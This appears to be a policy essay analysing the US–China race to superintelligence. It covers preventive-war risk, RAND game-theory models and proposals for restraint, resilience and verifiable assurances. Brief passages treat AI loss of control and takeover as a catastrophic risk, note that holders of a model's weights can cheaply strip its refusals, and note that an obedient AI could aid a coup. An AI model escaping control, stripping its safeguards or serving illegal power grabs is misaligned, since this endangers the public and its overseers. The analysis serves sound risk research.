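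Kreps says openly that her argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through published test results, computing capacity and similar signs, even if they keep the details secret. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. She hopes for gradual disclosure, backed by hardware audits and monitoring of energy use. Aschenbrenner's plan would make this harder, because he wants to move the leading researchers to a secure site and hide their work from China.

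Her argument also seems to depend more on openness than on speed, since a slow but visible project would reduce misunderstanding and a fast, secret one would not. But openness cannot solve the commitment problem, and speed could make it worse. Her Cold War example doesn't settle the matter, because the superpowers were also acquiring nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, and those forces may explain the later calm just as well as better information does.

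A group of experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) shared Kreps's concern about miscalculation, warning that limited transparency could increase the risk, especially as American companies pursue breakthroughs while China concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. Their warning supports her account of the danger more than her case for hurrying. Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is nearly right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and hurrying would add little clarity.

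### The argument since 2024

Later versions of the racing case are often milder. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because AI could soon alter the balance of power, and have limited time to set the terms of the competition. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they would also prepare for an agreement by developing ways for distrustful countries to verify each other's conduct. President Trump's version was "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*.

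Alexandr Wang has moved further. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. By late 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and was urging the industry to leave its "default path", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. His warning was mainly about losing control of AI, so it doesn't show whether he still thinks a controllable system would be worth racing for.

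Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund, and his forecasts have become bolder. In his November 2026 letter to investors, he predicts "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (2026). A hostile account, Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), adds that he thinks regulation and a slower rollout would be good for investments in AI, and that he puts the chance of a total government shutdown after a catastrophe at 10 percent. He was already willing in 2024 to give up part of the American lead for safety, and his point in the letter is about profits, so his view of regulation is less of a reversal than it may seem. According to Delo's summary of Aschenbrenner's recent interview with the *New Yorker*, he expects the development of superintelligence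 to set off a conflict.

Critics have doubted from the start that China would race as hard as Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed. Hanania argued in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant?* that a China focused on AI makes matters worse whether or not alignment is solvable, and the title suggests that loud American calls for a race could help cause one. Transformer reports evidence that the industry's claims about a race misrepresent Chinese priorities, and notes that some of the people making these claims want government contracts or lighter regulation.

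Even if China does compete in earnest, the United States may not get the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner's argument requires. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a cheaper open model that beat closed American ones on some benchmarks, according to *La nueva Guerra Fría y la impunidad de las élites tecnológicas* in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria. Benchmarks are a poor measure of how many months one country is ahead of another, and a lead could widen quickly if one side automated its research first. But if the gap stays small and the United States chooses to race, the result would be the close contest that Aschenbrenner considers the most dangerous.

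## The view that racing makes war more likely

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race to build superintelligence because he thinks the winner will be able to overpower everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but conclude that it gives the losing side a strong reason to attack before the race is over. They assume, without trying to prove, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational and well informed. They argue that anyone who believes these things firmly enough to race should also expect rivals to fight.

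### The argument in steps

Their case that a race leads to war has six steps, and somebody disputes each of them.

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. Fearon thinks this very unlikely. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with AGI could hardly ever escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.
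2. Governments understand the advantage and put their own survival first. People who doubt that leaders take superintelligence seriously reject this. Supporters of racing can hardly agree with them, since they expect China to race.
3. Rivals can tell that the project is getting close. Kreps thinks they will see too little to judge it properly, and Aschenbrenner would hide the research at secure sites. Katzke and Futerman reply that energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give the project away.
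4. The leading state can't convince its rivals that it will leave them alone. Katzke and Futerman leave this mostly unstated, but without it a rival could simply accept a settlement. Aschenbrenner's offer to China assumes that such a promise could be believable.
5. A rival would rather risk a limited attack than wait. It might use hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the victim's own fear of nuclear war would contain the fighting. Sceptics doubt that any leader would take this chance against a nuclear power.
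6. A limited attack could grow into a war between great powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept most of the reasoning up to this point, but expect the threat of sabotage to stop the project without a war.

If every step of the argument is correct, a state that races increases the risk of the kind of danger it is trying to avoid. To show that the state shouldn't race, Katzke and Futerman must also identify a safer alternative, and Aschenbrenner and Harris doubt that an early agreement could provide one.

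Katzke and Futerman hold that the advantage must arrive suddenly, because rivals would keep pace with a gradual one or step in to stop it. But a sudden advantage gives rivals less warning. The argument therefore holds only if rivals react to the construction of the data centres, which is visible by satellite, rather than waiting for the final leap in ability.

Katzke and Futerman argue that better security wouldn't solve the leading state's problem. If spies can steal the research, rivals keep up and the leader gains little from racing, but if they can't, rivals have to choose between submitting and using force. Moving the work to a few guarded sites would also make a single attack more effective.

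Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much the winner would gain. They suggest that a state might dominate a rival whose AI is far less capable, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Building a large lead would take time, during which rivals could steal the state's models or bomb its data centres. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced operations by foreign states. If they are right, a race is less likely to produce a dominant winner, but a government that expects one could still attack.

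The argument shows an inconsistency in the case for racing but doesn't establish how likely war would be. A government could accept every step of the argument, estimate the chance of war at a few percent, and still decide to race.

### Would leaders really strike?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the race might set off a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They take the danger of war seriously but give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack just to stop a rival's project.

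Superintelligence remains theoretical, and officials with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A preventive attack might also fail, since nobody knows whether hackers could do enough damage. Bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power, because the United States and China lead the race. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless.

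Rendall and his co-authors still think leaders might risk an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles off the island, and a rival's decisive advantage could look worse than those missiles did. An attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion, because officials could no longer dismiss the danger as science fiction and would have little time to find another way out. But an intelligence explosion might not be obvious when it came. They say that the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably already an early stage of one.

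An AI race could also lead to war through a crisis over Taiwan. The island's disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States, and a race that depended on its chips would add to the tension. Leaders who wouldn't start a war over data centres might still refuse to back down in a confrontation that had already begun, partly because they feared falling behind in AI.

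AI could also lead to war even if nobody believed that superintelligence would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster warfare would leave less time for decisions and tempt governments to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A weaker state that was falling behind might find this especially attractive, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that drone swarms could do great harm without clearly crossing the threshold for a nuclear response, so the two sides could easily misjudge each other.

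Miles Brundage calls one such danger a *flash war*, after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Automated military systems on each side would react to each other so quickly that serious fighting would begin before any leader understood what was happening. In his chapter of the collection, Brundage also argues that the Cold War may be a poor guide. The superpowers needed years of diplomacy, contact between their armed forces and thinking about deterrence to reach a fairly stable balance, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. Kreps also sees the early Cold War as a warning, but she would shorten the dangerous period, while Brundage fears that governments would have no time to build the arrangements that eventually made the nuclear rivalry safer.

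### When accelerating pays

A race can happen even if both sides know it is bad for them. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In the RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when an AI race has this form.

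In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One country builds AGI first and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which represents risks such as loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

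Suppose, using invented figures, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the extra chance is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives the expected payoffs for a low and a high shared cost.

| What the countries do | If c = 10 | If c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
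| Only one accelerates | 74 for it, 26 for the other | 44 for it, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

When the cost is 10, a country gets 74 instead of 60 by accelerating against a cautious rival, and 50 instead of 26 by accelerating against a fast one. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both were cautious. When the cost is 40, a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers to be cautious too, because it gets 60 that way and only 44 by accelerating. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it still prefers to accelerate. This is a *coordination game*, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

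In general, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

If the loss is larger than that, caution can be the better choice, but only if a country has some trust in its rival. In the example, it should keep the baseline pace only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely (24 divided by 40) to do the same. The two governments also have to agree about the danger. If one puts the loss at 10 and the other at 40, the first will accelerate, and the second will follow if it realises this.

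Repeated choices make cooperation easier in some circumstances. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and can earn something from ordinary AI progress along the way. If the countries must stick to one pace throughout, caution is stable when its returns in each round exceed those of accelerating alone by a large enough margin. With a cost of 10, that margin has to be about 1.6 if there is a 90 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, and 14 if the chance is only 50 percent. A country that accelerates alone may well earn more from better products, in which case caution does not meet this condition.

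Countries that can react to each other can also each promise to be cautious for as long as the rival is, and to accelerate permanently if the rival ever does. When AGI seems far enough away, this threat works as long as both countries are better off under mutual caution than in a race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats has less to lose from later punishment. In the RAND model, the chance of AGI is the same in every round. If that chance instead rises as the technology improves, cooperation will be hardest to maintain when the trailing state has the strongest reason to attack.

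Countries in the model cannot attack each other, an option that other RAND researchers have modelled separately. War is included only as part of the shared cost, which the countries bear when AGI arrives, whereas a preventive war would come earlier. The cost is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country cannot reduce it by holding back while its rival races. Abraham and her co-authors recognise that a second racer might add to the danger. In the example, if the second racer added more than 24 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival was racing.

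### If the other side races anyway

The usual reply to this view is that restraint by one side doesn't stop the other. A country that holds back alone still faces most of the dangers of a race and gives up its best chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues' basic model supports this reply, since a country in the model always does better to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a government would want to race only if it expected its rival to. They call this a *trust dilemma*, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. As they describe it, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. On these figures, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could keep the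 peace.

That result depends heavily on the 0, which makes being dominated only slightly worse than an ordinary race. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments consider being at a rival's mercy the worst outcome. If that outcome were worth −100 and the other figures stayed the same, a government would need to be about 93 percent sure that its rival would also show restraint. The required confidence falls again if the race would probably be disastrous for everybody. The case for restraint therefore depends on either good inspections or a widely shared belief that the race is nearly as bad as losing it.

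The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that good inspections are difficult because an inspector who sees enough to prove a country's compliance may also see its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. In a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less optimistic, because civilian and military AI are closely connected and often work in the same way. Companies that openly aim for superintelligence make the distinction harder still, because their next commercial model may also be a step towards it. Katzke and Futerman add that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it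 with much less computing power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, and they think no government is ever in that position. Racing can convince a rival that it has to race too, whereas restraint leaves room for agreements and, perhaps, deterrence. In 2025 they saw little sign of a real race, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and his co-authors say that China still isn't obviously racing.

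Their payoff table supports their argument less than they suggest. After counting the dangers of a race and the doubts about its prize, they give each country 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone also gets 3, and its rival gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. On these figures, racing never does worse than restraint and does better if the rival races, so any chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. But the table leaves out the danger that a country racing alone will be attacked. If that danger reduced the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

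A government can also act without waiting for its rival. Rendall and colleagues suggest giving away research on how to control AI, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This might signal goodwill, but it would do little to reassure a rival that feared domination through a perfectly obedient system. Brundage would put more pressure on rivals, proposing common safety and security standards backed by limits on access to advanced chips, trade sanctions and, in extreme cases, military threats. He says this differs from a surprise strike because the standards would define in advance what counts as a violation. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of war would be enough to enforce their agreement, so it would rely on much the same threat as MAIM.

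These answers show that a rival's decision to race can change, but not that one country's restraint would be enough. They also get weaker as it becomes harder to see what the rival is doing.

### Which arguments still apply if AI is controllable

Some arguments against racing depend on the risk that AI gets out of control and threatens the country that built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum calculate that if development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one arrived. Brundage thinks companies are already cutting corners, giving outside testers days or weeks when they once held models back for months. If AI can be controlled, these arguments lose most of their force, though hasty testing could still leave security holes or make misuse easier.

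The argument about preventive war is just as strong if advanced AI can be controlled, because it depends on what the leading state could do with an obedient system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five catastrophic risks, of which only an AI takeover requires misaligned AI. The other three are that somebody uses obedient AI to seize power, that rapid change causes successive breakdowns until society collapses, and that competition leads people to gradually hand over control. Flash wars also remain possible, since two systems can each follow their orders and still start a war that neither government wanted.

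Controllable AI could also be dangerous inside the winning country. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. An AI that always obeyed its operators would carry out illegal orders that a soldier could refuse. The risk of a coup should worry citizens and legislators more than a leader who expects to be in charge. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's assurance to other countries, because he relies on Congress and the courts to restrain an American project.

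Solving the control problem could make racing more attractive. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds its own. If control were certain, only the risk of war or some other disaster could deter it. In the RAND example, suppose that 30 of the 40 points of shared harm came from loss of control. Removing them would leave 10 and turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would then accelerate, even though the danger of war was as great as before.

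## The view that restraint, reassurance and resilience can prevent war

Several researchers, many of them at RAND, think the leading state should reduce the danger of war by making its AI industry hard to cripple, making its peaceful intentions easier to believe, and preparing for a world in which its rivals also have advanced AI. They would not have it threaten a rival's project or depend on finishing first for its safety.

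This view starts from the fact that frightened governments rarely attack. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an AI race leads to war only if leaders are interested in using force and decide that it is a good idea. Governments are often hostile to each other, but wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years. China's leaders might not even want to stop an American project. They could let the United States do the pioneering work, obtain the results through espionage, and try to put them to better use.

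### Three ways to avert an attack

A government can avert an attack by making it look futile, by making it more damaging to the attacker, or by making the alternative acceptable. Each approach changes a different part of Powell's condition. In the earlier example where war does little damage, the trailing state attacks because the leading state could later expect 85 percent of the value from fighting. To make a peaceful deal possible, the leading state could raise its chance of winning today from 50 to 71 percent, raise the damage to its rival from 10 to 31 percent of the value, or convince its rival that it would never take more than 63 percent. Smaller improvements on all three together would also be enough.

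Mueller calls the first approach *protect and preempt*. A state can shoot down incoming missiles, disguise and harden its facilities, and keep spare capacity so that no single loss stops the project. But it pays for all this in advance, and an attacker can pick whatever remains exposed, such as a chip factory, a power line or a leading researcher. Private companies run most of the American AI industry and may resist measures that make them less efficient. Protection also deters less well when attacking is cheap. A state that would not launch an invasion with a 1 percent chance of success might still try a hacking operation with the same odds. The approach can also include destroying the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war the state wanted to avoid.

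His second approach, *threaten and respond*, relies on retaliation. Destroying the attacker's AI industry might not deter a state that was losing the race, because the leader would lose more from the exchange. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse. Nuclear weapons help make such a threat believable against a large missile attack, but hardly against the sabotage of one training run. A state could make escalation look more likely by placing its data centres near civilians, which is the opposite of what *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends. A precise red line can also make a threat more believable, but the rival then knows how much it can do without provoking retaliation.

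Threats are least effective against covert attackers. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but the victim of a hack, a disloyal employee or even an assassination might never learn who was responsible. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment, and a victim that retaliates on a guess might hit the wrong country. Mueller is somewhat reassured that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage, but this is less reassuring if a delay of a few months could decide the race. He thinks better methods of tracing attacks are clearly worth having because they strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone.

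The remaining approach, *reassure and reward*, can work even if nobody can trace an attack, because it reduces the wish to attack. Japan's leaders began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Joint research, exchanges of technology and greater openness might make peace more attractive to them. However, reputations change slowly, governments judge actions more than words, and rewards can be withdrawn. Mueller therefore favours benefits that continue for as long as the rival behaves well.

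The three approaches can conflict. A state can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. The technology it shares may also help its rival attack. Mueller thinks most measures to protect an AI industry should not alarm rivals much, because they provide little offensive power. A trailing state that fears domination might disagree, since every backup data centre makes the leading project harder to stop. It might even strike sooner, before the protection is complete.

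### Getting through the transition without winning it

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a national strategy based on resilience. They consider an all-out race a serious danger to the United States when each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacks would be less tempting and would disrupt progress less. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, which will change quickly and could encourage aggression.

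AGI Rideout proposes measures that would be useful whoever was ahead in the race, and whether AGI arrived in two years or in twenty. They are not meant to win the race or slow it down. Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, depends on a long American lead, and MAIM depends on rivals recognising a dangerous project and being able to stop it. Frelinger and Mueller take their inspiration from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They would put avoiding disaster first and leave later leaders as many options as possible.

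The strategy could also make the United States less tempted to bomb Chinese data centres, because it could better withstand a Chinese lead. It would do less to reduce China's temptation to attack if China were behind, because China would need similar protection of its own. Countermeasures help only if they can keep up with the weapons. If superintelligence gave the first country to have it a decisive advantage, resilience would not protect the others.

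*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a more competitive reason for resilience. It treats the AI rivalry as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that copes well with that harm gains an advantage over its rivals.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He combines this with close intelligence on the rival's progress and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The main element of his proposal, which he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*, is protecting society as a whole, including through stronger cybersecurity and preparations for running essential systems when parts of them have failed. In his view, MAIM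 draws the opposite of the correct lesson from the Cold War, because peace held when neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to test new discoveries and factories would still have to produce new goods, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to act or submit. He thinks leaders on both sides will notice this and be calmed by it. He accepts that one sharp threshold could change the situation. The fast intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks describe would be such a threshold, and it would put the promises under the greatest strain.

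A government's promise not to sabotage its rival may not hold even without an intelligence explosion. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China each choose a policy once. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Later models add repeated choices, sudden "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. A government making such a promise therefore needs to give its rival some reason to believe it.

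### What could make restraint believable

Patell and Guest look for such reasons. They use the word *trampling* for threatening a rival state's survival.

Their model shows why even gestures of goodwill that require large sacrifices prove little. Suppose, using invented figures, that each side would lose 30 in a war, and that an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rival while a peaceful one would gain nothing. A peaceful government would sacrifice up to 30 to make a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive government would sacrifice up to 130, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to dominate its rival. An aggressive government would therefore be willing to make any gesture that a peaceful one would.

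The leader could instead face a penalty only if it breaks its word. If the penalty is above 100, even an aggressive government gains nothing by trampling, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces. The power shift problem makes it hard to find a penalty that large. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

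Aggressive leaders may also replace peaceful ones, or peaceful leaders may become aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem. In their model, the rival waits only if the chance that the leader will dominate it is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from domination. If domination would be four times as bad as war, the rival accepts a risk of up to 25 percent.

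That may make peace possible, because a rival is likely to be unsure about several things at once. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it for trampling. The overall risk is 12.5 percent, so the rival waits even without a promise. If it becomes certain of the first two, the risk rises to 50 percent, and American assurances have to cut it to 25 percent for the rival to wait. They might need to last only until the rival caught up. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is more promising under realistic uncertainty than in the worst case, where the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it.

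### Which assurances could a rival check?

Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures because each would probably be too weak alone. The table gives a rough assessment of how much a rival could check and how quickly the United States could change course.

| Measure | What a rival could check | How quickly the United States could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | The words, but not the intention behind them | Overnight |
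| Restrained officials in key posts | Their public records | With the next dismissal |
| A policy against first strikes | The published text | Overnight, with a new order |
| A law giving Congress more say over war | The text and the votes | Slowly by repeal, but overnight if a president ignores it |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules for AI systems | The published rules, but hardly the systems in use | Quickly, by retraining |
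| Limits built into AI chips | Possibly the chips, with technology still in development | Slowly, by replacing or altering the chips |
| AI chips kept abroad | The number and location of the chips | Slowly by building replacements, or at once by force |

The United States could quickly reverse most of the measures that it could introduce soonest. Giving private diplomatic assurances requires no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of its intentions. Regular talks can still reveal what officials care about, draw attention to shared interests such as curing diseases, and show whether the other side believes what it is told. They also let each new administration renew its predecessor's assurances, which helps a little with the type shift problem.

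In 2025, Mueller recommended talks between the United States and China about AI risks. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could be most useful after an unexplained failure at a data centre, when one government suspects sabotage and the other needs to respond quickly. It would not show either government what the other's AI can do, or prevent either from breaking a promise later.

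Limits built into AI systems would go further if they worked. A *model specification* is a document in which developers set out how they want a system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, so that American systems would refuse to help violate it. A rival could read the specification but would struggle to confirm that every system followed it, including any in secret data centres. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals cheaply, and a fully controllable system would presumably drop the rule if its owner ordered it to.

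Even a system that followed the rule could contribute to research that later produced weapons, or help build a successor without the rule. Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove, but the hardware might take several years to develop, and it would have to block dangerous abilities without blocking useful science.

Institutional measures are easier to observe, though American law leaves presidents a lot of freedom. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. But government lawyers have argued that air strikes in Libya in 2011 did not count as hostilities and that strikes in Syria in 2018 did not amount to war. Presidents can also delay telling the congressional intelligence committees about covert operations. Patell and Guest propose closing these gaps and stopping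 the Pentagon from limiting reports on its most secret AI weapons to a handful of legislators.

Congress has passed none of the recent bills to reform war powers, and a new law might not cover a first strike by AI-enabled weapons. One bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. New rules could also cause alarm by suggesting that the United States was close to having such weapons.

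Most of these measures would bind the government, although private companies lead American AI development. Patell and Guest doubt that rivals would distinguish much between the two. According to research they cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo system beat human players at the board game Go.

### Giving a rival something to hold

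Patell and Guest also describe stronger commitments, though they admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. One is *escrow*, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its promise. Computer chips would be better for this than money, because the United States could behave well until it got its money back and then attack. It could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. An American government strong enough to overpower a rival might also be able to seize the chips, but it would have to do so before the host country could destroy them.

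Another possibility is *active shields*, weapons designed so that they cannot be used in a first strike. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, which would only require it to track its location. A weapon that fired only after an enemy attack would be harder to build, because it would have to detect the attack reliably when both sides had reasons to feed it false information. Active shields would reassure rivals only if they made up a large part of the arsenal.

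The United States could instead set up a system that would automatically damage its own assets if it struck first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a milder automatic penalty, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. It is harder for a president to cancel an automatic penalty than to break a promise. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States might build new systems that lacked the trigger.

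### A cartel in place of arms control

An arms control treaty would bind both sides at once, but the overlap between civilian and military AI would make it hard to verify. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe call this the *dead zone* for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but to check an AI model they would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how people use it.

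Vaynman and Volpe would therefore give up on controlling AI itself and regulate how armed forces add it to weapons. They want military systems to remain visibly different from civilian ones, so that rivals can observe a build-up and have less reason to suspect a hidden one. Governments have created such differences before, often for other reasons. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell the two apart. Military AI could carry verifiable digital marks, run on distinctive chips or isolated networks, and record its reasoning for people to audit.

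A cartel of leading states and companies would set and enforce these standards. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt them to receive advanced military AI, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that buy civilian nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose the standards alone, because its chip export restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. They also think an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out too many governments and companies.

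Companies might join for commercial reasons. Wood with a recognised environmental certificate sells for more, and American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also do work that companies can't, such as the customs checks that support the Kimberley Process for diamonds. Armed forces will be major buyers of AI and could refuse systems that don't meet the standards.

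The proposal depends on three strict conditions, which Vaynman and Volpe set out in a note. Reaching AGI first must not give a state a massive advantage in eliminating its adversaries, disguising military systems as civilian ones must not bring large or lasting gains, and the rules must not expose companies' important secrets. The first condition excludes the case in which a trailing state has the strongest reason to attack. The cartel would also put its marks on weapons, whereas a government that fears superintelligence worries about a general-purpose system in a data centre, which may look like any other commercial product. The cartel could make an ordinary AI arms race easier to observe but would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival's next system to be decisive.

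## Whether the first holder would gain a decisive and lasting military advantage

The four views differ on policy partly because they differ on what superintelligence could do to a country with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks think the first owner of superintelligence might be able to disarm a nuclear rival. James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this is very unlikely. Governments could go to war over a mistaken belief about this, but what an attacker could do and how well a threatened state could protect itself would still depend on the technology's actual capabilities.

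Fearon sees two ways to escape nuclear retaliation: a disarming first strike and a perfect or nearly perfect defence. He doubts that AI will make either possible. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could make a successful strike realistic, perhaps by the mid-2030s.

### What it takes to disarm a nuclear power

Strategists call a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a *splendid first strike*. Nuclear powers make this difficult by keeping their weapons in several kinds of place, though Britain relies on submarines alone. The United States has missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China have these too, and also move missiles around on large trucks. An attacker knows where the silos are but needs an almost direct hit to destroy one. Trucks and submarines are easy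 to destroy once found, but they are very hard to find.

The attacker also has to hit all its targets at about the same time, before the rival can *launch on warning*, which means firing its own missiles as soon as its sensors detect incoming ones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could face enough retaliation to make victory worthless.

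A missile defence reduces the number of weapons that the strike must destroy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has 300 warheads and fires all that survive.

| Warheads destroyed by the strike | Surviving warheads stopped by the defence | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 30 | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
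| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 73% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker whose strike and defence each work 90 percent of the time would still almost certainly lose a city. The table assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently, but real failures would tend to happen together, because an overlooked submarine carries many warheads and a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool others. For the same average success rate, this makes it more likely that no warhead gets through, but makes a failure much worse.

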